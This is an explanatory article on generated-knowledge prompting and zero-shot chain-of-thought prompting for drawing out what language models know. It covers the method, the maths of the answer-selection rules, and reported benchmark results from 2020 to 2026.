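# Generated-knowledge prompting and zero-shot chain of thought as ways to draw out what a language model knows

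## What a language model stores and how a prompt draws it out

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. The wording around a question can determine whether the model answers correctly, even though the network stays the same. Two prompting methods make use of this. *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced generated-knowledge prompting, which has a model write some facts about a question and then supplies those facts along with the question. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) introduced zero-shot chain of thought, which has the model write out its reasoning step by step before it answers. Both are forms of elicitation, which means getting a model to state or use knowledge it already holds, here by prompting alone.

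Both methods add text that a language model generates without looking anything up. It is a little odd that this text helps at all, and far from obvious when to believe it. Both puzzles go back to how a model produces text.

### One token at a time

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and every other token less. The program running the model then adds one token to the text, either the most probable one (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities (sampling). If it adds "all", the model runs again on "So long and thanks for all" and gives "the" a probability of 0.77.

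Answering a question is the same procedure. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" and a cue that an answer comes next, a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and once "Charles" is in the text, "Darwin" becomes the likely continuation. For a question $q$ and a response made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$, the probability of the whole response is a product, which *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) writes as

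$$p(y \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, q).$$

The model predicts each token from the question and $y_{<i}$, everything it has written so far, so its own text becomes input to its answer. Apart from formatting that marks whose turn it is, a sentence the model wrote affects the next token through the same calculation as a sentence the user typed. The model can later write that an earlier sentence was wrong, but that sentence stays in the context.

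### What the weights hold

Training on the same prediction task sets the numbers inside the network, called weights or parameters. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the model has to predict "Virginia Woolf" after "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". When it predicts the wrong name, the training program adjusts the weights to make the right one more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the weights come to store a great many facts that no one entered. Information stored in the weights is called parametric knowledge, as opposed to text in the prompt or text that a search returns.

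Much question answering depends on the knowledge a model stores during training. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compares models trained on anonymised text with ordinary ones. On LAMA, a set of short factual queries, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 40.3% after ordinary training and 3.8% after training on anonymised text.

Both models in that comparison answered closed-book, meaning from parametric knowledge, without documents or search. The term "closed-book" comes from Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020). Their paper, *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, compares the setting to a student taking an exam without notes. They trained versions of Google's T5 model to answer trivia questions this way. On the TriviaQA test set, the version with 220 million parameters scored 29.1 and the one with 11 billion scored 50.1. They also pointed out that ordinary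 training does not guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact.

A language model is much more likely to recall a fact that appears often in its training text. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, worked with nanochat, a family of small models whose entire training corpus of about 97 million documents is public, so they could sort questions by whether the corpus contained the answer. When it didn't, a 1.9-billion-parameter model correctly answered 0.8% of the questions in one set and 1.5% in another. When it did, accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found in more than fifty documents as for answers found in one to five. But the same model still got only about a fifth of the answerable questions in the first set right, so a model often can't produce a fact on request even when the fact was in its training text.

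### Prompts, examples and thinking

A few-shot prompt contains worked examples of the task, typically a handful of questions with their answers, followed by the new question. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question and perhaps an instruction or a fixed template. For generated-knowledge prompting, Liu and colleagues wrote five demonstrations for each task to show the model what a useful fact looks like, whereas for zero-shot chain of thought, Kojima and colleagues used the same sentence, "Let's think step by step", for every task.

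Since then, developers have trained models to write out their reasoning before answering. Jurafsky and Martin describe a stage of training on problems that have several steps and a clear right answer, such as mathematics or logic puzzles. The resulting reasoning models produce a reasoning trace, also called "thinking", which is text that comes before the final answer, without being prompted for it. Some models, called hybrid models, let the user turn the trace off. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) used them to compare answers with and without a trace while keeping the weights, and so the parametric knowledge, fixed.

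### Direct and elicited answers

Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Cascades*, describe all of this in one notation. A direct answer $a$ is a single draw from the model's distribution over answers given the question:

$$a \sim p(a \mid q).$$

An elicited answer takes two draws. The model first writes some text $k$, which may be a list of facts or a chain of reasoning, and then answers with that text in view:

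$$k \sim p(k \mid q), \qquad a \sim p(a \mid q, k).$$

The same model can both write $k$ and answer, or one model (the generator) can write $k$ and another (the inference model) can answer. When $k$ consists of sentences of supposed fact, we call them knowledge statements. Few-shot examples join the condition on the right-hand side.

Liu and colleagues used the question "penguins have how many wings?", phrased as a fill-in-the-blank sentence, in one of their demonstrations. They wrote the knowledge statement below to go with it, but the step-by-step text is made up for illustration.

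| Way of asking | Text $k$ that comes before the answer | Answer | Drawn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | None | Two | $p(a \mid q)$ |
| Generated knowledge | "Birds have two wings. Penguin is a kind of bird." | Two | $p(a \mid q, k)$ |
| Step by step | "A penguin is a bird. Its flippers are its wings, and it has one on each side." | Two | $p(a \mid q, k)$ |

Liu and colleagues wanted the statements in their demonstrations to turn the question into a short deduction, so they avoided ones like "Penguins have two wings", which answer it directly.

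A good $k$ can change the probabilities a lot. One test item reads "the word children means [blank] or more kids". Without $k$, the inference model gave "one" a probability of 0.37 and "two" 0.35, so it got the item wrong. When the generated sentence "The word child means one kid" was added before the item, the probability of "two" rose to 0.91.

But the generator won't produce a good sentence every time. The overall chance of an answer is an average over everything the generator might write:

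$$\sum_k p(a \mid q, k)\, p(k \mid q).$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the generator writes the helpful sentence half the time and otherwise writes something useless that leaves the probability of "two" at 0.35. The overall probability of "two" is then 0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.63. If the other half of the sentences are instead misleading and lower the probability of "two" to 0.05, the average is 0.48, still above the direct answer's 0.35. If misleading sentences are much more common than that, the advantage disappears. (Liu and colleagues combine several statements by a different rule, so this example shows the general logic, not their algorithm.) In practice, nobody can sum over every possible $k$, so people sample one, or sample several and take the most common answer.

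This sum need not equal $p(a \mid q)$, because the two are probabilities of different events. $p(a \mid q)$ is the probability that the answer immediately follows the question, while the sum is the probability that it follows some intermediate text. The textbook rule that averaging over a hidden variable recovers the original probability therefore doesn't apply, and training doesn't force the two values to agree. For this reason, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) use separate symbols for them in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*. If the two always agreed, elicitation could not change how often a model is right.

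Neither draw checks whether $k$ is true. The probability $p(k \mid q)$ measures how likely $k$ is to follow the question, and a widespread misconception can be very likely text. A model could also write "Penguins cannot fly. Birds that cannot fly have no wings", and the second draw would then be conditioned on that text and might well return "none". Dohan and colleagues describe systems in which a verifier labels each thought valid or invalid, but the verifier is an extra component with its own variable, and neither prompting method includes one by default.

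### Three kinds of failure

Marking an answer wrong doesn't show why the model got it wrong. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, ask which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis. A model that names another band may never have learned the fact. It may have learned the fact but be able to recall it only in the other direction, when asked where Oasis first played. Or it may write "Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk" in its reasoning trace and then misuse the fact, still naming a different band.

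Calderon and colleagues distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it stores but fails to recall. They call a fact encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context like its training text, such as the original Wikipedia passage cut off just before the answer. They call it recalled if the model can also answer ordinary questions about it.

If the model never learned a fact, it needs a document that supplies it, or it should decline to answer. If the fact is in the weights but the prompt fails to draw it out, a better prompt may be enough. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, tested this distinction on three small open models. They asked each question six times and identified the questions the model never got right and those it got right every time. Then they changed the prompt. Some changes were meant to cause errors, such as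 putting wrong answers to other questions first, but even a request to be factual and precise caused some. With that request, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Across the prompts, the models gave wrong answers to 4% to 24% of the questions they had earlier got right every time.

Simhi and colleagues next tried to repair the errors by adding an instruction to be accurate. This fixed between 9% and 51% of the errors on questions the model had earlier got right every time, but at most 3.2% of the errors on questions it had always missed. This is good evidence that a prompt can only draw out what the model has stored, but six failed attempts don't prove that a fact is absent from the weights. Some of the facts the model always missed might well count as encoded under Calderon and colleagues' more generous test. An instruction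 to be accurate is also a much cruder prompt than one that has the model write down related facts.

A model can also misuse a fact that is already in its prompt, though this gets less attention. Liu and colleagues had two experts label knowledge statements that had changed a model's answer. Among the statements that turned a right answer into a wrong one, the experts judged 39% harmful and 21% helpful, meaning that the inference model went wrong even though the statement supported the correct answer. The sample was small and the experts agreed only moderately, so the exact share means little. Gu and colleagues saw something similar when their 1.9-billion-parameter model answered only 47% of the questions in their first set correctly, despite being given a passage containing the answer. Larger models presumably make better use of such passages. An earlier study, *Can Generative Pre-trained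 Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021), found that models struggled both to remember details and to answer questions about what they had remembered. One remedy it suggested was to ask the model explicitly to recall relevant knowledge, which is close to what both prompting methods later did.

### Confabulation, abstention and the hallucination rate

Even when a model lacks a fact or can't reach it, it still computes probabilities for the next token, and the program still picks from them. The output therefore looks like an answer unless training or the prompt has made "I don't know" a likely continuation. A false statement produced this way and presented as recalled fact is a confabulation. Roberts and colleagues noticed this in T5, which gave realistic-looking answers when it was unsure.

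A model can instead abstain, by declining to answer or saying that it lacks the knowledge. The hallucination rate is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, and abstentions are counted separately. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore have different hallucination rates. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about named entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both matched the reference descriptions 38.8% of the time. Llama's hallucination rate was 30.0% and Gemma's was 58.7%, because Llama abstained on most of the questions it got neither right nor wrong, while Gemma hardly ever abstained.

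Some published figures use another denominator. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) divides wrong answers by the number of questions a model failed to get fully right. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a published rate of 81%, so it was wrong on 81% of the other 61%, or about 49% of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku, with 16% correct and a published rate of 26%, was wrong on about 22% of all questions. Newer models have replaced both, but it is still worth converting published rates to a share of all questions before comparing them.

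An abstention can also contain confabulations. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that do not exist and reviewed 64 responses in which the model had properly declined. In 23 of them, the model went on to make specific claims about related concepts, and 11 of those 23 responses contained something false or invented.

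## How generated-knowledge prompting works

Unlike a direct question, generated-knowledge prompting needs a prompt that gets useful statements out of the generator and a rule for turning many statements into one answer. Liu and colleagues built both and tested them on commonsense questions with a fixed list of possible answers. Their generator was GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI whose largest version has 175 billion parameters. In most experiments, the inference model was the much smaller 11-billion-parameter version of T5, either as it came (zero-shot) or after extra training on question answering (fine-tuned).

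### Writing the statements

The generator's prompt consists of an instruction, five demonstrations and the new question. For NumerSense, a test set of sentences about everyday things with a number word missing, the instruction is "Generate some numerical facts about objects." Each demonstration shows a question, the label "Knowledge:" and a helpful statement. The prompt ends with the new question and the same label, so the model is likely to continue with a similar statement.

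GPT-3 completes this prompt 20 times. At each step, the program samples only from the most probable tokens that together hold half of the probability (nucleus sampling with p = 0.5). This gives some variety and keeps out unlikely words. A statement ends at a line break or after 64 tokens. The program discards blanks and repeats, so some questions have fewer than 20 statements. For CommonsenseQA 2.0, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is true, five longer statements per question worked best instead.

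The demonstrations in the penguin example stop one step short of the answer because a generator tends to copy the form of its examples. If every example stated the answer, GPT-3 would probably answer the new question in one step and phrase the answer as a fact, leaving T5 little to do except copy it. Any mistake GPT-3 makes when asked directly would then reach T5 as "knowledge". A statement about birds in general avoids this problem, because GPT-3 can get it right without having stored anything about the wings of penguins. T5 can often make the remaining deduction.

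Liu and colleagues didn't strictly follow their own rule against giving away the answer. One NumerSense demonstration pairs the question of how many feet are in a yard with the statement "A yard is three feet." For CommonsenseQA 2.0, they used Google search snippets as the demonstration statements, and the snippet for "Greece is larger than mexico" gives both areas and works out how much larger Mexico is. Some of GPT-3's statements probably gave the answer away too. The guidelines for the human evaluation count the example "You take the subway back and forth to work five days a week" as helpful for a sentence in which "five" was the missing word.

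### From many statements to one answer

The next step puts each statement in front of the question, which makes one augmented question per statement. The original question also stays in the pool:

$$q_0 = q, \qquad q_m = [k_m \,\|\, q] \quad \text{for } m = 1, \dots, M.$$

Here $\|$ means joining two pieces of text, and $M$ is the number of statements. The inference model never sees two statements together. For each prompt, it computes a probability for every answer choice by adding up the log probabilities of the choice's tokens and rescaling, so that the choices sum to one. The final answer is the choice with the highest probability under any single prompt:

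$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \; \max_{0 \le m \le M} \; p_I(a \mid q_m).$$

Liu and colleagues also tried two other rules. The mixture rule replaces the inner maximum with a sum over the prompts, which is close to the average over $k$ in the previous section. The product rule multiplies the probabilities instead.

The rules can disagree. Suppose a question has two choices, X and Y, and three statements, with these invented probabilities:

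| Prompt | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| With statement 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| With statement 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| With statement 3 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| **Maximum** | 0.70 | **0.92** |
| **Sum (mixture)** | **2.18** | 1.82 |
| **Product** | **0.0274** | 0.0248 |

Three of the four prompts favour X, and so do the mixture and product rules. The maximum rule gives Y because 0.92 is the largest number in the table. Under this rule, the third statement alone determines the answer, whether or not it is true.

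X only narrowly wins under the product rule. If the third statement had lowered X to 0.07 instead of 0.08, Y would have won, because one very small factor can make the whole product small. The mixture is less sensitive to a single low value. Even if X fell to zero in the last row, X would still lead by 2.10 to 1.90.

The argument for the maximum rule is that most statements are useless and a few are decisive. A useless statement barely changes the probabilities, so it has little effect on the maximum, but it dilutes the good statements in a mixture. On the development set of QASC, a dataset of eight-choice school science questions, zero-shot T5 scored 48.16% without statements, 58.32% with the maximum rule, 56.26% with the mixture and 55.94% with the product. The maximum rule scored highest, but most of the gain came from adding statements, whichever rule was used.

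Some real decisions were very close. One NumerSense sentence reads "an easel can have [blank] or four legs". From the question alone, T5 gave "two" and "three" probabilities of about 0.45 each, with "two" slightly ahead. Adding the statement "A tripod is a kind of easel" raised "three" to 0.46, so T5 got the item right, although the statement has the relationship backwards. On a CommonsenseQA 2.0 item about whether golfers try to get the higher score, the inference model's probability for "yes" rounded to 1.00 when it had no added statement. With the statement "The player with the lowest score wins", its probability for "no" also rounded to 1.00. The right answer, "no", won by a margin too small to show at two decimal places. When a model's highest probability is close to 1 whichever statement it is given, that probability isn't a very good guide to which statement to trust.

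### Results in 2021

Statements from GPT-3 raised the accuracy of zero-shot T5 on the full NumerSense test set from 64.05% to 72.47%. The best earlier result was 66.18%. Zero-shot accuracy also rose from 44.89% to 55.00% on the QASC test set, and from 39.89% to 47.26% on the development set of CommonsenseQA, which has five-choice questions about everyday situations. These gains were large at the time, but all of the models are now long out of date.

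To test whether the content of the statements mattered, Liu and colleagues replaced them with either random sentences that GPT-3 wrote without seeing the question or 20 of GPT-3's direct answers to the question. The table gives accuracy on the development sets, so the figures differ slightly from the test results above.

| Test set and inference model | Question alone | Random sentences | GPT-3's answers | GPT-3's facts |
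|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumerSense, zero-shot | 67.5 | 68.5 | 73.0 | **78.0** |
| QASC, zero-shot | 48.16 | 49.35 | 52.48 | **58.32** |
| CommonsenseQA, zero-shot | 39.89 | 21.79 | **51.84** | 47.26 |
| QASC, fine-tuned | 81.75 | 82.18 | 81.53 | **84.02** |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0, fine-tuned | 69.9 | 70.37 | 69.22 | **72.37** |
| CommonsenseQA, fine-tuned | 85.18 | **85.42** | 84.93 | 85.34 |

In four of the six rows, facts did clearly better than anything else, including GPT-3's own answers. This is decent evidence that the facts added something that asking GPT-3 directly did not bring out. Fine-tuned models gained less, presumably because they already got most of the easy items right.

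In the last row, facts raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA by only 0.16 points, while random sentences raised it by 0.24. Random sentences also raised accuracy in four other rows, by up to 1.2 points, so a gain of that size is weak evidence that the knowledge in the facts helped.

The other weak spot is zero-shot CommonsenseQA, where GPT-3's answers helped T5 more than its facts did. GPT-3 was much better than T5 at this test, scoring 71.58% on its own with a few examples in its prompt, so its answers were useful to T5. When given facts instead, T5 still had to infer the answer, which could be difficult. For a question about what satellite navigation has replaced, for example, the demonstration statement was "Electronic maps are the modern version of paper atlas." Asking GPT-3 directly, without T5, would have given better results on this test and on zero-shot QASC, where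 GPT-3 alone scored 66.09%. But on NumerSense, T5 with GPT-3's facts scored 78.0%, compared with 60.5% for GPT-3 alone.

The comparison with retrieved text was also mixed. Sentences from Wikipedia and a database of general facts brought the NumerSense test score to only 65.10%, well below the score with generated statements. Google snippets did about as well as generated statements on CommonsenseQA 2.0 (73.3% against 73.03%). On QASC, the comparison text was the pair of facts used to write each question. With these facts in the prompt, zero-shot T5 scored 76.89% on the development set, 18.6 points higher than with GPT-3's statements. Much of the information T5 needed was therefore missing from GPT-3's statements or too hard to pick out.

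### Generator size and the number of statements

When T5 answered questions using facts written by GPT-3, some of the gain may have come from passing knowledge from a large model to a small one, because GPT-3 had about sixteen times as many parameters. In a cleaner test of elicitation, GPT-3 both wrote the statements and answered the questions, and its accuracy on NumerSense rose by 9.0 points. That result, on one test set with one model, is the best evidence in the original work that a model can fail to use knowledge it holds and then use it once the knowledge is in the prompt.

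Larger generators helped more. With T5 as the inference model on NumerSense, statements from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 added 10.5 points, and those from the 6.7-billion version added 5.0. The versions with 1.3 and 0.4 billion parameters gave no significant improvement. Smaller inference models gained more. The smallest T5, given GPT-3's statements, matched the 3-billion-parameter T5 without them.

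On QASC, accuracy rose with the number of statements, levelled off at 20 and then began to fall. Liu and colleagues suggest that a larger batch contains more noise. The maximum rule would make this worse, since each extra statement is another chance for a bad one to produce the highest probability.

### The human evaluation

Accuracy doesn't measure whether the statements were true, so Liu and colleagues had their two experts label up to 50 statements from each of NumerSense and QASC. The experts weren't told whether each statement had changed the model's answer to a right or a wrong one. They judged 83% of the statements factually correct, 72% helpful and 13% harmful. A harmful statement contradicts the right answer or supports a wrong one, such as "A game of chess has two outcomes" when the right answer is three.

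Factual statements tended to be more useful. Of the statements that corrected an answer and that experts called helpful, 95% were factual. Of those that misled the model and that experts called harmful, 86% were non-factual, but this figure rests on very few cases. The published percentages imply that about 70% of the sampled statements had corrected an answer, so a full sample of 100 would contain about 30 misleading statements, only about a dozen of which were also called harmful.

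A more serious limit is that the sample contained only statements that had changed whether T5's answer was right. It excluded false statements that left a wrong answer wrong and true statements that confirmed a right answer, so the 83% is not an estimate of how often GPT-3 wrote true statements. Statements that the maximum rule had passed over were slightly less factual and less helpful, which suggests that the share of true statements overall was somewhat lower. The overall percentages also depend on how many of the sampled statements had misled T5. If more had, the share of helpful ones would have been smaller.

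### Self-talk, recitation and generate-then-read

In *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk*, published a year before Liu and colleagues' paper, Shwartz, West and colleagues (2020) had small models such as GPT-2 write their own background text by generating questions and answering them. One test item mentions an internship and asks which of two people, Brett and Ian, found a job less quickly after graduating. The program supplies the opening "What is the purpose of" and the model completes it with "the internship?" The program then supplies "The purpose of the internship is" and the model adds something like "to help people find jobs". The program keeps only the completed answer, called the clarification.

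Self-talk chooses an answer much as the maximum rule does. The program joins each choice to each clarification, measures the probability the model assigns to the whole text, and scores each choice by the clarification that gives the highest probability. The main difference is in the prompt. Self-talk uses question openings that people write for each task, whereas Liu and colleagues' demonstrations let the generator write any kind of fact.

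Self-talk clearly beat the plain model on four of six test sets. On PIQA, which is about practical tasks, test accuracy rose from 63.4% to 69.5%. But on CommonsenseQA it fell from 34.0% to 26.9%. When Liu and colleagues reran self-talk on the CommonsenseQA development set with GPT-3 writing and T5 answering, it reached 45.37%, up from 39.89% and less than two points behind their own method. Much of their method's improvement over the original self-talk therefore probably came from better models.

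Shwartz and colleagues also asked crowdworkers about clarifications that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. The workers judged only about 40% of them helpful, excluding those that nobody could understand. The figure for GPT-3's statements was 93%, although the tasks and judges were different. One explanation for the low figure is that a clarification can raise the probability of the right choice by mentioning related words, even if it adds no useful fact. A gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model has recalled anything, at least with models as small as these.

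Two later methods generate longer text and aim at factual questions. In *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) have a model recite a passage, like a paragraph from Wikipedia, and then answer from it. They compare this to a student who can't name the tenth decimal of pi but can recite the digits and count. The prompt includes example questions paired with suitable passages. The program samples 20 passages, takes one answer from each and returns the most common one. For questions that combine several facts, the model recites several passages in a row, and each can build on the last.

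Compared with direct prompting, recitation raised exact-match accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, from 25.76% to 28.70% for Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM and from 31.45% to 35.84% for OpenAI's Codex. Part of the gain may come from voting, since only the recitation results used a vote over 20 attempts. The comparison with chain of thought on HotpotQA, where each question needs more than one fact, is fairer because both methods used 20 samples. PaLM scored 23.73% with chain of thought and 26.46% with recitation.

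In an error analysis of recitation on TriviaQA, the 20-billion-parameter model UL2 gave the right answer about 81% of the time when its passage contained that answer, and about 21% of the time when it didn't. For 21% of the questions, none of the 20 passages contained the right answer. For another 20%, at least one passage led to the right answer, but the vote selected a different one. In the example with X and Y, voting would choose X by three votes to one, whereas the maximum rule would choose Y. Voting is the better method there if the third statement is false, and the worse one if that statement is the only one relevant to the question.

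In *Generate rather than Retrieve*, Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022) use the simplest method, which they call generate-then-read. In its zero-shot form, they instruct the model to write a background document for the question, then give the same model the question and the document and instruct it to refer to the document. They use no demonstrations and only one document, which the model writes by greedy decoding.

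With InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, this raised exact-match accuracy from 20.9% to 28.0% on Natural Questions and from 18.6% to 24.6% on WebQuestions. On TriviaQA the gain was only 1.5 points, to 59.0%. In a second set-up, Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reader on ten documents per question. Simply sampling ten documents produced a lot of repetition, so they sorted example questions and documents into ten clusters and had the model write each new document from the examples in a different cluster. This added 2.2 points on average.

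In this second set-up, generated documents did better than retrieved Wikipedia passages on two of the three test sets. They did worse on Natural Questions (45.6% against 50.1%), mainly because many of those questions have answers that change over time, and a model's weights can't supply a fact newer than its training data. Combining both kinds of document worked best.

| Method | What the model writes | What guides the writing | How the answer is chosen |
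|---|---|---|---|
| Self-talk | Short answers to its own questions | Question openings for each task | Best single clarification |
| Generated knowledge | Up to 20 short facts | Five demonstrations | Highest probability under one fact, or under the question alone |
| Recitation | 20 passages | Example questions with passages | Majority vote |
| Generate-then-read (zero-shot) | One document | An instruction | The answer given with that document in view |

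Recited passages and background documents are supposed to contain the answer. Yu and colleagues measure the quality of their documents by how often an accepted answer appears in them. For the question of which city had Zeus as its patron god, InstructGPT's document begins with the statement that it was Olympia. The second step is mostly reading, so an error in the document carries over to the answer. Liu and colleagues' short facts leave more for the inference model to work out, and including the question without any added statement as one of the prompts gives some protection when every statement is bad. The zero-shot form of generate-then-read has no such protection.

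### Tests on newer models

Recent tests are less favourable. In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) compared eight prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice test sets in subjects such as medicine, physics and mathematics. In one technique, Self-Generate, the model writes a background document and then answers with that document in context, much like generate-then-read. Across eight models that did no reasoning of their own, including versions of Llama and Mistral, average accuracy was 48.27% with a direct question and 47.17% with Self-Generate. The difference was significant on one statistical test but not on another. Prompts that asked for reasoning raised accuracy by about four points on the same models.

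The loss was larger and clearer for four open-weight reasoning models from the Qwen3 and GPT-OSS families. Their average score fell from 70.84% to 67.89%, and Self-Generate did worse in 29 of 40 combinations of model and test set. None of the other techniques made a measurable difference. Preet and colleagues point out that only Self-Generate replaces the question's context, while the others mostly add an instruction. It may also be that a reasoning model already writes the facts it needs in its trace, where it can still reconsider them, so a separate document adds little except its errors.

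This is good evidence against asking a current model for a background document before every multiple-choice question. It is weaker evidence against Liu and colleagues' method, because Self-Generate used one document and no vote, and Preet and colleagues did not tune the prompt for any model. The models they tested were also well behind the strongest of 2026. The original maximum rule is harder to use now because it needs a probability for every answer choice, and many commercial services return only text.

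Researchers still use the two-step design for other tasks. *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning* (2025), for example, lists it among the prompting methods behind its framework. The first step is now also tested separately. *Beyond Questions* (2026) introduces BeQu, a benchmark that gives models open-ended prompts and checks the knowledge statements they write against reference texts. Commercial models produced the best statements, with several open-weight models close behind, and the effect of more reasoning varied by model. BeQu avoids the main limitation of the 2021 human evaluation because it doesn't select statements by their effect on an answer. However, it measures whether the statements are true, not whether they help answer a question.

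Generated knowledge seems useful when a model is given a misleading document. In *Micro-Act*, Huo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models on two collections of multiple-choice questions, ConflictBank and KRE, in which each question came with a passage supporting a wrong answer. On ConflictBank, GPT-4o chose the right answer only 5.40% of the time when it answered from the passage, but 15.40% of the time when it first wrote out what it knew and then compared this with the passage. On KRE, its accuracy rose from 43.80% to 55.30%. Generated-knowledge prompting beat all the other existing methods in the comparison with each of the four models, though their own new method did better still.

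Even so, GPT-4o followed the misleading passage or chose another wrong answer on most of the ConflictBank questions. Huo and colleagues found that models sometimes invented reasons why the passage and their own statements were compatible. GPT-4o did this more often than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The tests also favour any method that draws attention away from the passage, because the passage is always wrong. On questions where the passage agreed with what the model knew, generated-knowledge prompting made GPT-4o-mini less accurate than answering from the passage. Outside a test, nobody knows in advance which kind of passage the model has been given.

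## How zero-shot chain of thought works and where it helps

Unlike generated-knowledge prompting, zero-shot chain of thought needs no demonstrations, only one fixed sentence. The model then writes the facts and steps likely to follow that sentence and finishes with an answer. This works very well for arithmetic. The gains are much smaller on questions that mainly require knowledge, and one of the largest of these gains in the original results came from how the prompt asked for the answer.

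### Two prompts

Kojima and colleagues prompt the same model twice. The first prompt gives the question $q$ and then starts the answer with "Let's think step by step." After that opening, a worked solution is a more likely continuation than a bare answer. The second prompt repeats all of this text, including the solution the model has just written, and adds a phrase that calls for the answer in a particular format. For arithmetic the phrase is "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and for five-choice questions it is "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is". If $t_1$ is the opening sentence and $t_2$ the answer phrase, the two steps are

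$$k = \text{greedy}\big([q \,\|\, t_1]\big), \qquad \hat{a} = \text{greedy}\big([q \,\|\, t_1 \,\|\, k \,\|\, t_2]\big).$$

Here $k$ is the chain of reasoning. The program uses greedy decoding in both steps, so there is only one chain per question.

One of the arithmetic problems asks how long Megan's candy will last if she gets 11 pieces from her neighbours and 5 from her sister, and eats 8 a day. When prompted for the answer directly, InstructGPT wrote "3 days". With the step-by-step sentence, it first wrote that Megan had 16 pieces, then spread them over two days, and the second prompt produced "2". To answer directly, the model has to do both the addition and the division inside the network before it writes the first token of the answer. In a chain, it writes down the 16 first, so that number is already in its input when it does the division.

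A small program then extracts the answer by taking the first number, the first capital letter among the options, or the first "yes" or "no" in the output. If the model writes "probably 375 and 376", the program records 375. This method of extraction affects some of the results below.

### The wording of the instruction

Kojima and colleagues tried 16 opening phrases on MultiArith, a set of 600 school math problems that take several steps. The table shows eight of the phrases.

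| Opening phrase | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7 |
| "First," | 77.3 |
| "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." | 72.2 |
| "Let's think" | 57.5 |
| "The answer is after the proof." | 45.7 |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8 |
| "Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer." | 18.7 |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5 |
| No phrase | 17.7 |

All nine phrases that encourage reasoning helped, by between 28 and 61 percentage points. The three irrelevant ones, such as "Abrakadabra!", didn't help at all, so adding words to the prompt is not enough. The famous sentence, "Let's think step by step," beat "First," by only 1.4 points, or about eight problems out of 600. "First," doesn't mention thinking, but a series of steps naturally follows it.

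Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, tested four common phrases for prompting step-by-step reasoning with Llama 3.1 8B on seven test sets and found that the choice of phrase made very little difference on average.

The size of the model mattered much more. On GSM8K, a set of harder school maths problems, the step-by-step sentence raised PaLM's accuracy from 2.1% to 2.4% at 8 billion parameters, from 7.0% to 10.5% at 62 billion, and from 12.5% to 43.0% at 540 billion. It slightly lowered the accuracy of the smallest version of InstructGPT on MultiArith. A chain helps only if the model gets most of the individual steps right, which small models in 2022 couldn't do.

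Worked examples still did better than the sentence alone. With eight examples that included reasoning, InstructGPT scored 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K, compared with 78.7% and 40.7% for the sentence. With eight examples that gave only answers, it scored 33.8% and 15.6%. But the examples have to suit the task. When Kojima and colleagues used reasoning examples from CommonsenseQA for the MultiArith problems, accuracy was only 27.0%. The sentence avoids this problem because it isn't specific to any task.

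### Arithmetic and knowledge

Kojima and colleagues tested InstructGPT on twelve datasets and ran almost every test twice, once with an answer phrase that named the format, such as "The answer (Yes or No) is", and once with just "The answer is". The chain-of-thought prompts put "Therefore" in front of these phrases. The table shows six of the datasets.

| Test set | Direct, format named | Step by step, format named | Direct, plain phrase | Step by step, plain phrase |
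|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (several steps) | 17.7 | **78.7** | 22.7 | **79.3** |
| GSM8K (several steps) | 10.4 | **40.7** | 12.5 | **40.5** |
| AddSub (easy sums) | **72.2** | 69.6 | **77.0** | 74.7 |
| Coin Flip (tracking a coin) | 12.8 | **91.4** | 53.8 | **87.8** |
| CommonsenseQA | **68.8** | 64.6 | **72.6** | 64.0 |
| StrategyQA | 12.7 | **54.8** | **54.3** | 52.3 |

Zero-shot chain of thought greatly improved accuracy on MultiArith and GSM8K, regardless of the phrase used to ask for the final answer. It slightly lowered accuracy on AddSub, where problems need only one or two operations.

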